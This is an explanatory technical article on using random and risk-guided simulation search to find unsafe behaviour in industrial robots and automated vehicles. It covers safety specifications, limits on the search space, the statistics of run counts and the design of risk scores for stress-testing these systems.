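# Random and risk-guided search in simulation for finding unsafe behaviour in autonomous systems

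## What must be in place before a search can start

Random search and risk-guided search are methods for finding dangerous situations in simulations of autonomous systems, such as industrial robots, driverless cars and aircraft collision-avoidance equipment. An analyst puts a model of the system into a simulator with a simulated person or vehicle, varies how that person or vehicle acts, and watches for a run that breaks a safety rule. Random search draws the variations from a fixed distribution, without using the results of earlier runs. Risk-guided search gives each run a risk score, based on how close it came to danger or how severe the danger was, and uses the scores so far to choose later runs.

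Most safety analysis of industrial robots is still done without such a search. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024), a doctoral thesis about robots that share a workspace with people, describes current practice as based on human reasoning, experience and checklists. These are enough for simple installations, but in complicated ones hazards often arise from interactions between components that each work as specified, and analysts overlook them. Physical trials could injure someone, and early in a project there may be no machine to test.

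Random and risk-guided search need only a simulator that accepts inputs and returns what happened. The system being tested can be a black box, meaning that its workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. A large neural network is a black box in practice, even to an engineer who has all its weights. Formal verification, another option, exhaustively explores an abstract mathematical model of the system, which somebody has to write first. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this approach often has difficulty with large problems.

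The methods come from several fields. Engineers have long run Monte Carlo studies, in which they draw conditions at random, simulate many times and count the failures. Random search uses the same procedure to find a failure. Control engineers developed falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate a written requirement. Around 2010 they worked out how to compute the margin by which a signal meets such a requirement, which a search could then minimise. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied guided search to an aircraft collision-avoidance system under the name adaptive stress testing. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, used the search algorithm that Lee's group had used to control a simulated factory worker. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026),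 a textbook for advanced students rather than for specialists in any one of these industries, now covers all these methods within one framework.

### The parts of the search problem

The simulation has two interacting parts, the system under test and the tester. The system under test is the robot, vehicle or controller whose safety is in question. Huck sensibly includes the sensors, tools and protective fences around a robot, since a gap in a fence can hurt a worker as badly as a bug in the code. The tester is the simulated entity whose actions the search varies to provoke unsafe behaviour, not the analyst who runs the study. In a robot cell, the tester is usually a worker. For a mobile robot it may be a moving obstacle, and for a car, another car. Corso and colleagues call the tester an "adversary", which perturbs the environment through "disturbances".

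Each run needs two inputs, a scenario and a behaviour. The scenario fixes the starting situation and the conditions, such as where everyone stands, what the road looks like and whether it is raining. The behaviour is the sequence of actions the tester carries out, together with continuous parameters such as walking speed. The actions of the system under test are an output, which follows from its own programming and the tester's actions.

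Next, the analyst has to write a safety specification, which is a rule that labels every simulated state safe or unsafe. Huck gives two specifications for a robot cell. Let v be the speed of the robot's fastest joint, dᵢ the distance between the robot and body part i, and Fᵢ the estimated contact force on that body part.

- Rule A forbids contact with a moving robot. A state is safe if v = 0, or if dᵢ > 0 for every i.
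- Rule B forbids only contact that is too hard. A state is safe if, for every i, either dᵢ > 0 or Fᵢ lies below the limit for that body part.

A slow arm that brushes a worker's hand breaks rule A but satisfies rule B. The limits in rule B come from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, which sets separate values for each region of the body. The analyst may be stricter than the standard. In some of his experiments, Huck labels a collision unsafe from 70% of the limit upwards to catch a more varied set of dangerous contacts.

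A small error in the specification can make a search report the wrong behaviour. Huck's thesis prints the formula for rule B with the inequality reversed, although the explanation beneath it is correct. A search using the printed formula would report every harmless touch as a violation and label the bone-breaking ones safe. Testing the specification on a few states that are obviously safe or unsafe takes a few minutes and would expose the error. It also shows whether the simulator provides the quantities the rule needs at each time step. If the simulator gives distances but no forces, rule B cannot be used.

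Some requirements can be checked in each state separately, while others concern a stretch of time. Corso and colleagues give an aviation example of the first kind, that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Their example of the second kind is that a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Checking this requires the whole run, or at least a clock stored in the state. They also separate safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. One recorded run is enough to refute a safety property, but no finite run can refute a liveness property that has no deadline, so such properties make poor targets for a search.

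With these pieces the task has an exact form. Write M for the simulator, s₀ for the starting state, S for the set of all simulator states, B for the set of behaviours open to the tester and *spec* for the safety specification. Running behaviour b from s₀ produces a sequence of states:

M(s₀, b) = (s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

Given M, s₀, S, B and *spec*, the problem is to find an unsafe behaviour, which is a behaviour b in B whose sequence contains at least one state that *spec* labels unsafe. The analyst doesn't have to list the unsafe states beforehand, and usually couldn't. The analyst can use *spec* to check any single state, but needs the search to find out which states are unsafe and whether the system can ever reach one. If the scenario also varies, as it normally does in vehicle tests, s₀ must be chosen as well as b.

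An unsafe behaviour is evidence of a hazard, meaning the underlying flaw or dangerous situation, and the two should be counted separately. For example, a robot that brakes too slowly is one hazard, but a search may report several unsafe behaviours because a worker can run into the robot from the left or the right, with or without a part in hand.

Huck's version of the problem assumes that the system under test responds the same way each time the tester does the same thing. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because industrial robots mostly run fixed programs. Where something does vary, such as the stopping distance under different loads, *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) advises assuming the worst case. The robot-workplace studies look for faults of design, configuration and programming. They leave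 out random component breakdowns, for which safety engineers have older, well-established methods.

### A worked example on a grid

Huck illustrates the problem with a world small enough to check by hand. A worker starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves one square at a time in the +x, −x, +y or −y direction. A robot is working at (0, 3). The state consists of the worker's coordinates and whether the robot is working or stopped. Under the specification, the worker must not reach the robot while it is working, so the only unsafe state is (0, 3, working).

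A sensor monitors some of the squares around the robot and triggers a stop when the worker enters one of them. Because of sensor delay and braking time, the robot takes as long to stop as the worker takes to move two steps.

In the first run, the worker takes the direct route, (+y, +y, +y). Two of these steps lead through monitored squares, which gives the robot just enough time to stop, and the run ends safely in (0, 3, stopped). In the second run, the worker goes round the side, (−x, −x, +y, +y, +y, +x, +x). This path stays outside the monitored area along the column at x = −2 and turns towards the robot only at the end. The worker crosses just one monitored square before arriving, so the robot gets one step of warning instead of the two it needs, and the run ends in (0, 3, working). This seven-step detour is an unsafe behaviour, and the hazard behind it is a monitored area that is too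 thin on one side for the robot's stopping time.

With four choices at each of seven steps, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences, and a computer could try them all. If the analyst allowed only three steps, perhaps because three are enough to reach the robot, there would be only 64. Among these, only the direct route reaches (0, 3), and it is safe. The analyst could run all 64 sequences, correctly conclude that none causes a violation, and still miss the flaw present in the simulator.

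Huck acknowledges that a person would spot this flaw by looking at the drawing. The drawing isn't much help in a realistic cell, where the stopping time depends on the arm's speed and posture, the worker can lean or reach over the monitored zone, and there may be compiled software whose source code nobody on site has seen.

### Choosing what the tester can do

There is no general rule for choosing the set of behaviours. Huck leaves the level of detail to the analyst to decide case by case, and the simulator limits how detailed the behaviours can be. The tester can calculate the number of possible sequences in advance, which is |A|ⁿ for n actions in a row, each chosen from |A| options.

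The virtual worker in the 2021 workplace study shows how quickly the number of possible action sequences grows. Huck and his co-authors gave it six ways of walking (stop, straight ahead, and turns of 45 or 90 degrees to either side) and six postures of the upper body (upright, and bending in five directions). Any walk combines with any posture, so there are 36 actions. A run consists of eight actions of 200 milliseconds each. It lasts only 1.6 seconds, in which a worker walking at the study's 1.6 metres per second covers about two and a half metres, but there are 36⁸ possible sequences, or roughly 2.8 trillion. For a comparable workstation, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) reports about half an hour of computing for 500 runs. At that rate, running all 2.8 trillion sequences would take around 320,000 years.

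The list of actions deliberately omits arm movements, because even six arm positions per step would have multiplied the number of sequences by 6⁸, about 1.7 million. Instead, whenever the robot comes near, the study checks geometrically whether any permitted arm position could touch it, and if so, counts this as contact. More generally, a detail that would greatly enlarge the set of behaviours can sometimes be moved into the specification, though this makes the rule more pessimistic.

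Continuous parameters enlarge the search space further. The other 2021 study by Huck and colleagues describes a worker's behaviour as a sequence of actions plus a list of numbers that specify how the actions are carried out. In its example, a worker feeds parts to a robot arm while an automated vehicle carries the finished ones away. Each sequence consists of six actions chosen from four (walk across, pick up, wait, put down), which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. The three parameters are the worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the worker puts the part down. Because these parameters are continuous, each sequence has infinitely many versions. Even with only five values per parameter, each sequence has 125 versions, which makes 512,000 behaviours in total.

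The search should include only parameters that could plausibly affect safety, and each needs a lower and an upper limit. For example, walking speed determines whether the robot can stop in time, and the place where the part is put down determines where the hand goes.

Sequence length is the easiest choice to get wrong, as the grid shows. It determines how far the tester can travel and how many things can go wrong one after another. It also affects the size of the search space more than any other choice, because the space grows exponentially with length. In the virtual-worker study, a ninth action would have made the space 36 times as large.

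### Ruling out impossible orders of work

Many of these sequences make no sense. A worker cannot put down a part before picking it up, or pick it up from a table on the other side of the room. Simulating such sequences wastes the search's budget, which is the number of runs or the computing time it may use. According to Huck, it can also drive the simulation into a deadlock.

In one workstation, a worker fetches a part from a storage table, places it in front of a robot, walks back to the middle of the room and starts the robot from a control panel. Later the worker stops the robot and returns the part. The worker has ten possible actions: two walks, picking up and putting down the part at each of two places, pressing each of three buttons, and drawing back the hand. With ten choices at each step, there are 10¹² possible sequences of twelve steps.

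Huck writes the rules as an automaton, a diagram of locations joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for an action, and some arrows have a condition that must be met before they can be followed. A variable P records where the part is, with 0 meaning in storage, 1 in the worker's hands and 2 at the robot. The arrow for putting the part down at the robot requires P = 1, and following it sets P to 2. The worker can press the three buttons only if P ≠ 1, since pressing them takes a free hand. A sequence of actions is feasible if it follows arrows from the start and meets every condition along the way. For example, the worker can walk to the storage table, pick up the part and draw back the hand. Walking there and then putting the part down is infeasible because the worker isn't holding the part.

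The thesis reports 17,441 feasible sequences of up to twelve actions. Tracing the printed automaton gives that number for sequences of exactly eleven actions, and about 49,000 for all lengths up to twelve. On either count, fewer than one in ten million possible sequences remains. So few remain because the worker never has more than five of the ten actions available at once, and after every reach or button press can only draw back the hand. In the smaller example with the vehicle, similar rules cut 4,096 sequences to 266, so a budget of 300 runs is enough to try each one once.

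The worker's automaton is a formal model, but it describes only the worker. Braking time, the laser scanner and everything else that determines whether a given sequence is dangerous are in the simulator. Huck also examined a gearbox assembly station in two versions, one without safeguards and one with a light curtain in front of the robot. The worker's automaton allowed the same 366 sequences in both, although the curtain made many of them harmless. To model the whole system formally, the analyst would also have to describe the robot and the safety rule as automata, as Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues did for the first workstation, and this requires knowing how the robot responds. Someone testing a sealed controller can still write the worker's automaton from the work instructions.

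Huck keeps the automaton that checks feasibility separate from the simulator so that the search depends less on the simulator's internal variables. In principle, the simulator could do this check itself by looking up where the part is before each action.

### How wide the space should be

Narrowing the search space lets the same number of runs cover more of it and keeps the results relevant. Five hundred runs can search a space of 266 sequences thoroughly, but they cover almost none of a space of 2.8 trillion. A wide space also includes collisions that could only happen if a worker behaved absurdly, which someone then has to sort out from the rest.

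However, the purpose of searching is to find dangers that nobody thought of, and each restriction is a guess, made before the first run, about what does not matter. The rule that a worker needs a free hand to press the buttons excludes a worker who nudges one with a hip. ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, requires an analysis to cover mistaken behaviour as well as the intended workflow. Some restrictions are hard to notice because they lie in the choice of actions. In the vehicle example, "walk across" is a single action along a fixed path, and Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their search therefore cannot find hazards that arise when the worker strays from that path. Similarly, no amount of searching would have found the grid-world flaw if "walk to the robot" had been a single action.

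As a compromise, Huck and colleagues suggest keeping the space wide but starting near normal work. They measure how far a sequence is from the intended one by the smallest number of basic errors that turns one into the other. The basic errors are inserting an action, leaving one out, replacing one, and swapping two neighbouring actions. For example, swapping the last two steps of the workflow gives a distance of 1. The search tries the feasible sequences in order of increasing distance, so if the budget runs out, the most erratic behaviour goes untested.

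The assumption that real mistakes are mostly small departures from the routine is plausible, but the study does not measure it on actual workers. Across the search settings, the dangerous behaviours were on average between 2.6 and 3.2 errors away from the intended six-step workflow, so a search limited to single errors would have missed many of them. On this evidence, rules that exclude physically impossible behaviour are safe to impose from the start, but rules about what a sensible person would do are better used to decide which behaviours to test first.

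### What crash records can add

For vehicles, much of the choice lies in the scenario, and analysts can draw on large public records of failures, which are rarely available for robot cells. Test programmes already use these records by hand. Experts study past crashes, write a template, such as one car braking in front of another, and vary a few numbers within it. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, object that such a template varies only the two cars' speeds and ignores surroundings such as roadworks. Most search methods have the same limitation because they look for the worst numbers within a template fixed in advance.

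To fix this, they took the categories from the crash records. They started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and dropped those with a blacked-out description, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which the vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235. Road type, the movements of the two vehicles and the presence of a work zone defined 25 possible templates, of which 14 occurred in the data. The most common, two vehicles going straight at an intersection with no work zone, accounted for 104 crashes. Only nine crashes happened in work zones.

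Choosing records by frequency would have left out those nine. Parashar and Fan kept the rare kinds by grouping the records into 20 clusters and generating one test from each. Four of the generated tests contained a work zone, one of them by mistake, and only those four ended in a collision at the first attempt. The driving policy repeatedly hit the traffic cones. The failure itself is of little interest because the policy was a simple car-following rule, not a commercial product, but a search over speeds and gaps could not have found it because such a search does not add cones to the road.

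Records can also supply the road and the starting positions. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) rebuilds reported crashes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap and uses a language model to infer where each vehicle started. A reconstruction counts as successful if the vehicles collide within five metres of the reported place, with roughly the reported points of impact and direction of travel. Of 100 randomly sampled reports, it successfully reconstructed 52. Seventeen failed because the site had a bridge, a tunnel or some other change of level that the map conversion flattens, ten because the report was incomplete, and eight because the reported location made no sense. In the other 13, the simulated vehicles did not collide.

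*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accident data for their low cost and the small effort they require. But only some accidents reach the simulator, and its default settings determine in large part which ones. CARLA does not normally let a vehicle cross a solid line or drive against traffic, so Salsabil and Elbaum had to merge lanes in the map and replace the route planner before they could simulate head-on crashes. Head-on crashes then made up 23 of the 52, the largest group, which an analyst who accepted the defaults would have excluded unintentionally.

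The choice of database matters as much. In the records that Parashar and Fan kept, 91% of crashes happened at intersections. Salsabil and Elbaum used general crash reports rather than reports of automated-vehicle crashes, and 36 of the 52 crashes in their set happened away from intersections. Part of the gap is due to the filters each team applied, but a search space modelled on either set alone would be skewed.

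A single reconstructed crash is also only one point in the space. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to translate each crash report into Scenic, a programming language in which positions and speeds can be probability distributions, so that one crash yields a family of related scenarios for the search to draw from. In CARLA, with the open-source software Autoware driving, these scenarios consistently produced the intended traffic violations, but they stay close to crashes that have already happened, mostly to other drivers and older software. Records are therefore a good reason to add a road type or a work zone to the space, but not to remove something because it has never appeared in them.

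## Running a random search and reading its result

With the search space settled, a random search repeats the same five steps until the budget runs out:

1. Draw a sequence of actions at random, and a value for each continuous parameter, such as walking speed, between its limits.
2. Run the simulator from the starting state with these inputs.
3. Apply the safety specification at every time step, and stop the run at the first unsafe state.
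4. Log the inputs, the outcome and the seed, which is the number that starts the random number generator and makes the same draws repeatable.
5. Reset the simulator to the starting state.

The check has to cover every time step because an action usually spans many of them, and a robot arm can strike a worker and move away before the action ends. Runs also need a time limit. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tested a mobile robot that carries parts across a factory floor. They ended a run when the robot reached its goal, when a collision broke the safety rule, or after 30 seconds of simulated time. Without the limit, a simulated worker standing in front of the robot's scanner could stall the search indefinitely.

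Huck logged the actions, the parameters and the highest risk score for every run that ended in an unsafe state. The tester also needs to count the safe runs, because the calculation below uses the total number of runs. A tester who saves the random seed can replay a whole search. When one of Huck's searches missed a hazard he had built into the robot cell, he reran the search with the same seed and watched where the virtual worker went.

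Resetting the simulation between runs ensures that each run starts from the same state. If a part stays in the gripper after a run, for example, the outcome of the next run depends on what came before. A simple test of the reset is to run one behaviour at the start of the search and again after a few hundred others, then check that the two logs match.

### How many runs it takes

Let p be the probability that a single run, drawn at random, turns out unsafe. If the runs are independent, three results follow.

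- On average, the first failure appears after 1/p runs.
- All n runs are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.
- A 95% chance of at least one failure requires (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

If one run in a hundred is unsafe, a random search takes 100 runs on average to find the first failure, but 37% of searches will find nothing in 100 runs. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure requires 299 runs.

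These formulas can be applied to one of Huck's robot cells, which had fences on three sides and a pressure-sensitive mat across the open front. A worker could walk round the mat and reach in from the side. Huck ran ten random searches of up to 320 runs each, and four of them missed the hazard. He gives an average of 203.4 runs to discovery, but this counts each unsuccessful search as 320 runs, so it underestimates 1/p. The ten searches made about 2,034 runs in total and found the hazard six times, which puts p near 0.3% and 1/p near 340. At that rate, 39% of 320-run searches should miss the hazard, close to the four in ten that did. A tester would need about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. These figures are rough because they are based on only six hits.

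A single search that stops at its first failure gives a poor estimate of the failure rate p, so it is worth continuing. If the true p is 1%, one divided by the number of runs averages 4.7% over many such searches, because the few that find a failure early give much higher estimates. If the tester fixes the number of runs beforehand and completes them all, the number of failures divided by the number of runs is correct on average.

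### What a clean result is worth

Often the search finds no failures, and the same formula then gives an upper limit on p. If p were above 3/n, the chance of n runs without a failure would be below 5%. So after n clean runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. After 500 clean runs the limit is 0.6%, and after 20,000, the number in each search of the mobile-robot study, it is 0.015%.

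The 95% means that among systems with a p above the limit, at most one in twenty would pass the test. It does not mean that this particular robot has a 95% chance of being safe. A clean result also does not show that the robot has no flaws. Corso and colleagues point out that proving that there are none by testing a black box could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples, although confidence grows with each sample.

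The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Suppose that exactly one of Huck's 17,441 feasible work sequences is unsafe. A search that draws them all with equal probability will hit it in 0.006% of runs. If that sequence is a shortcut that workers take one time in ten, the rate on the factory floor is 10%, and that rate determines the workers' risk.

Within its scope, though, this bound is something that a guided search does not provide, because guidance changes the distribution from run to run.

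### Choosing a distribution

The easiest method is to draw each action separately, with equal probability for every option, which needs no preparation. Huck did this for the virtual worker with 36 combinations of steps and postures. But a worker who picks a new direction every 200 milliseconds mostly wanders, so the resulting p has no practical meaning beyond this style of movement.

When some actions are possible only at certain moments, choosing actions at random one at a time also makes some sequences more likely than others. At the workstation where the worker fetches a part, places it at the robot and starts the machine, the worker has five options when at the centre of the room with empty hands, two in most other situations, and only one after each reach or button press. The normal opening of the job, up to pressing the start button and drawing back the hand, takes ten actions and has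 a probability of 1 in 800. Pressing the same button five times, drawing back the hand each time, also takes ten actions but has a probability of 1 in 3,125. These probabilities depend on the number of options at each step, not on how often workers do these things.

To avoid this, Huck computed the full list of feasible sequences from the worker's automaton and drew from it with equal probability. The hit rate then estimates the share of listed sequences that are unsafe, averaged over the speeds and other parameters. This is a good choice for finding design flaws because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which mistakes are likely, but the list must be short enough to compute.

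The share of random runs that fail estimates how often the system will fail in use only if the search draws conditions as often as they occur in real operation. Corso and colleagues therefore define the probability of failure under a model of how likely each disturbance is, which is written by experts or derived from data. Such models are hard to obtain for human behaviour because, according to Huck, they require large amounts of data and are valid only for the task on which the data was collected. Drawing conditions at their real frequency also means that rare failures take many runs to find. To show that fewer than one run in a million fails, a tester needs three million runs without a failure, which would take about 125 days at the robot workstation's 3.6 seconds per run. Testers can shorten this by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and correcting the result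 with weights.

Software testers also have to choose a distribution to draw test inputs from. Chen, Kuo and Liu observe in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* that testers use an "operational profile", a record of how people use the program, to measure reliability, and often use a uniform distribution to find bugs. They add that neither distribution is generally chosen to find as many failures as possible.

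### Two robot workstations

Huck's experiments provide enough data to estimate the likely results of a random search. The estimates below, which Huck did not make himself, apply the formulas above to his counts and assume draws with equal probability from the list of feasible sequences.

At the workstation with the start button, all of Huck's methods together found 22 unsafe sequences among the 17,441, so p is 0.13%. (His text and table differ by one, which hardly changes the result.) His budget of 500 runs gives 0.63 expected hits and a 47% chance of finding at least one unsafe sequence. A 95% chance takes about 2,400 runs, nearly five times the budget. If the true number of feasible sequences is nearer 49,000, as the printed automaton suggests, the chance with 500 runs falls to 20%.

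So a tester who ran 500 random simulations at this workstation would be more likely than not to see no unsafe runs. The tester could then correctly state that at most 0.6% of runs are unsafe. But 0.6% of the 17,441 sequences is about 105, so the statement is compatible with all 22 dangerous sequences that Huck found, and with many more.

The gearbox assembly station is much easier to search. In the version without safeguards, Huck found 56 unsafe sequences among 366, so p is 15% and the first failure should appear after six or seven runs on average. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure takes 19 runs. Random search takes longer when the safeguards are better, because fewer sequences are unsafe. In the version with a light curtain in front of the robot, Huck found only 13 unsafe sequences among the same 366, and a 95% chance takes 83 runs.

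These estimates are optimistic in treating an unsafe sequence as unsafe every time. Many sequences lead to a collision only at some walking speeds or hand positions, which the search also draws at random. If the 22 sequences caused a violation at only half of their parameter settings, p would halve, and a 95% chance of at least one violation would take about 4,750 runs. The estimates may also be pessimistic, because the 22 and the 56 include only the sequences found so far, and every further one would raise p. Nobody knows the true totals, because finding them would require simulating every sequence at every combination of parameters.

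For a short list, it is better not to draw the same sequence twice. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, note that theorists usually assume repeats are allowed because the mathematics is simpler, while practitioners have always objected to running a test again. At the gearbox station, 500 draws with repeats will leave about 93 of the 366 sequences untried. Without repeats, 366 runs cover them all, and the tester can use the other 134 to try some of them at different speeds. Ruling out repeats matters less on the long list, where it reduces the runs needed for a 95% chance from about 2,400 to about 2,200.

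### Building a fair baseline

Researchers also use random search as the baseline against which they measure guided methods. A carelessly built baseline makes any guided method look good.

In the mobile-robot study, the simulated worker could walk at up to 1.5 metres per second and turn at up to 90 degrees per second, with both values set at every step. When Huck and colleagues drew these values purely at random, the worker frequently walked into walls and other fixed obstacles, and the baseline performed weakly. They therefore drew only from actions that would not hit a fixed obstacle within the next time step. This is still random search, because the rule uses the floor plan and not the results of earlier runs.

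The more runs are wasted, the more such a repair helps. If four out of five runs end against a wall before the worker can get near the robot, random search needs five times as many runs to find its first failure. A guided method that learned only to avoid walls, and nothing about the robot, would then appear five times as good as random search.

The safety specification can also distort the comparison. Huck and colleagues did not count a collision if the worker walked into a stationary robot, or into a moving one from behind, since neither shows a fault in the robot. A worker who wanders at random could easily cause many such collisions.

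Both searches should also use the same prior knowledge. In the workstation experiments, Huck gave both the same feasible sequences, the same parameter limits and 500 runs each, and repeated each search with ten seeds. If only the guided search had been restricted to feasible sequences, the comparison would partly have measured the value of the automaton. The guided search found fewer unsafe sequences than this stronger random search at one of the three workstations.

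### Spreading the tests apart

Independent random draws leave gaps and clusters. Adaptive random testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 2001 for ordinary software, tries to spread the tests more evenly. In its basic form, the tester draws k candidates at random, measures each one's distance to the nearest earlier test that passed, then runs the farthest candidate and discards the others. Suppose that earlier runs passed at walking speeds of 0.6 and 1.4 metres per second, and the new candidates are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. Their distances to the nearest earlier run are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so the next run uses 1.0. The method uses the positions of earlier passing tests but ignores how close those tests came to danger.

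Spreading tests out, as adaptive random testing does, helps only if failures lie close together. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which covers 140 papers, describes three patterns that failing inputs can form: compact blocks, narrow strips and scattered points. Earlier studies of faulty programs found blocks and strips more often than points. When failures cluster in these ways, the neighbours of a passing test will probably pass too, so a distant test is more likely to find a failure. In an early experiment on 12 published numerical programs with planted errors, adaptive random testing needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

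Arcuri and Briand (2011) argued in *Adaptive random testing* that the evidence for this method came from artificial simulations or from programs that failed unreasonably often, and that counting tests ignores the time spent calculating distances. In their experiment, with 3,727 deliberately altered programs and nearly ten trillion test cases, adaptive random testing was highly inefficient. On a well-known exercise program that classifies triangles, plain random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when they compared small test sets of equal size and ignored calculation time, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than plain random testing to find a failure.

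Bertrand Meyer, whose group had developed a version of the method for object-oriented programs, conceded much of this in *Testing insights* (Meyer, 2011). He agreed that testing should be judged by the number of faults it finds in a given time. His group's version needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long to reach the first fault, as its paper had stated. But he objected to evidence from planted faults. In his experience, they resemble typing errors, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, rather than the errors of reasoning that make real bugs interesting. His group tested delivered software that contained its programmers' own mistakes.

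The evidence that Huang and colleagues collected nine years later had the same two weaknesses. More than 55 studies had used artificial faults, and only 12 had found real ones. Of the papers with experiments, 73% counted the tests needed to find the first failure, while about 8% measured the time needed. The survey concludes that adaptive random testing is generally more effective per test than random testing but may be less efficient overall.

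The objection about time is much weaker for a slow simulator. With ten candidates per run, a search of 500 runs requires about 1.25 million distance calculations. If the distance is a simple formula, these take a computer about a second, compared with half an hour for the simulations. The triangle program, by contrast, ran so fast that the calculations took up nearly all the time.

The small gain at equal numbers of tests is the more serious objection. The evidence also comes mostly from small problems. Of the 73 papers with simulated failures that Huang and colleagues examined, 96% used inputs with two dimensions, and no more than four papers tried any particular number of dimensions above four. A worker's behaviour with six actions and three parameters has more than four dimensions.

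It is also unclear what "far apart" should mean for sequences of actions. One option is to count the basic errors that separate two sequences, but a small difference can decide whether a run is dangerous, so a safe run is little evidence that similar runs are safe. For example, the workstation with the start button has a second button, which starts the robot with the scanner's safety stop switched off. Two sequences that differ only in which button the worker presses are as close as possible by this count, yet one may be harmless while the other ends in a collision.

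Walking speeds and starting positions fit the assumption better. If a worker at 1.6 metres per second reaches the arm before it stops, a worker at 1.7 probably does too. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) uses the method on this kind of input to spread out the starting scenarios of automated-driving tests. Each scenario consists of the test vehicle's position, heading and destination, and the types, positions and headings of the other moving objects.

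Present evidence favours spreading out these continuous inputs and drawing action sequences at random without repeats. But tests deliberately spread apart are not independent, so the 3/n limit does not apply to them. A tester who needs that limit should reserve some of the tests for plain random draws.

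## Writing the risk score that guides a search

A random search needs only a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" from the safety specification, but a guided search needs more information. At Huck's workstation with the start button, a batch of 100 random runs has an 88% chance of containing no violation. All 100 runs are then labelled "safe", so the search has no basis for favouring any of them when it chooses what to simulate next.

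*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) compares the two kinds of feedback on a driving function. The search fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next run. In each search, the result was either a solver's status, which takes only a few separate values, or the car's largest sideways displacement, which varies continuously. With one of the two selection rules, the status added nothing to the model until the search happened to enter the critical region. The displacement gave the model useful information, but only one of the two selection rules combined with it gave results without outliers. Neither rule did so with the status.

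The ideal score would be the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one, but the tester has no list of unsafe states from which to calculate it. Huck therefore builds a score from quantities already available from the simulator, such as distances, speeds and forces. The score does not include how likely the behaviour is, unlike rewards designed to find the most probable failures.

Huck's first requirement is that the score agree with the specification, which is easiest if both use the same quantities. If they disagree, the search may find behaviours that score highly but break no rule. The second requirement is that the score differ between safe runs, ideally even when the runs differ only slightly. In any region where the score is constant, it guides the search no better than a pass-or-fail result would.

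### A score for robots that work beside people

Let v be the speed of the robot's fastest link, d its distance from the nearest part of the worker's body, F the estimated contact force and F_max the force limit for that body part. Huck's score for a single state is:

- r = 0, if v is at most 0.25 m/s
- r = e^(−d), if v is above 0.25 m/s and there is no contact
- r = 1 + F/F_max, if v is above 0.25 m/s and there is contact

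The distance is in metres. A tester who enters millimetres by mistake gets r = e^(−300) for a near miss at 0.3 metres, which is effectively zero. The simulator calculates r at every time step, and the run's score is the largest value. If there are several robots, the simulator does this for each and keeps the highest score.

The force comes from a simple model in ISO/TS 15066, which treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k and assumes that all the impact energy goes into compressing it. This gives F = v√(kμ), where v is now the relative speed at impact. The effective mass μ combines the robot's mass m_R and the body part's mass m_H through 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. If the robot traps the hand against a table, the hand cannot recoil, so μ equals m_R.

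As an example, assume a robot mass of 10 kg (the value Huck uses in his plots), a stationary 0.6 kg hand, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and a force limit of 150 N. The last column shows the verdicts under Rule B, which forbids only contact that is too hard.

| Situation | Calculation | Score | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 0.2 m/s, hand 0.3 m away | below the speed threshold | 0 | safe |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s, hand 0.3 m away | e^(−0.3) | 0.74 | safe |
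| Robot at 0.5 m/s hits a free hand | 1 + 103/150 | 1.69 | safe |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s traps the hand | 1 + 433/150 | 3.89 | unsafe |

Three of the four situations are safe, but their scores differ, so a search can move from the first towards the last. Above the speed threshold, the score agrees exactly with the rule, because the score reaches 2 when the force reaches the limit.

Below the threshold, the score and the specification can disagree. Under the same assumptions, a robot that traps the hand at 0.2 m/s presses with 173 N, which breaks rule B, but the score is 0. The search checks the specification separately, so it would still record such a violation if it found one, but the score would not guide it there. Setting the score to 0 only when there is no contact fixes this.

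The "+1" in the last line ensures that any contact at speed outranks any near miss. An earlier score by Huck and colleagues, in their study of the virtual factory worker, lacked it. On contact, that score was F/F_max. Without contact but within 1.5 metres, it was the force that a collision would cause, divided by the limit, multiplied by e^(−d) and capped at 1. Suppose a robot passes 0.1 metres from the hand at a speed that would cause 300 N. The earlier score is 1 for this near miss and 0.4 for a gentle touch of 60 N. The later score reverses the order, with 0.90 for the near miss and 1.40 for the touch.
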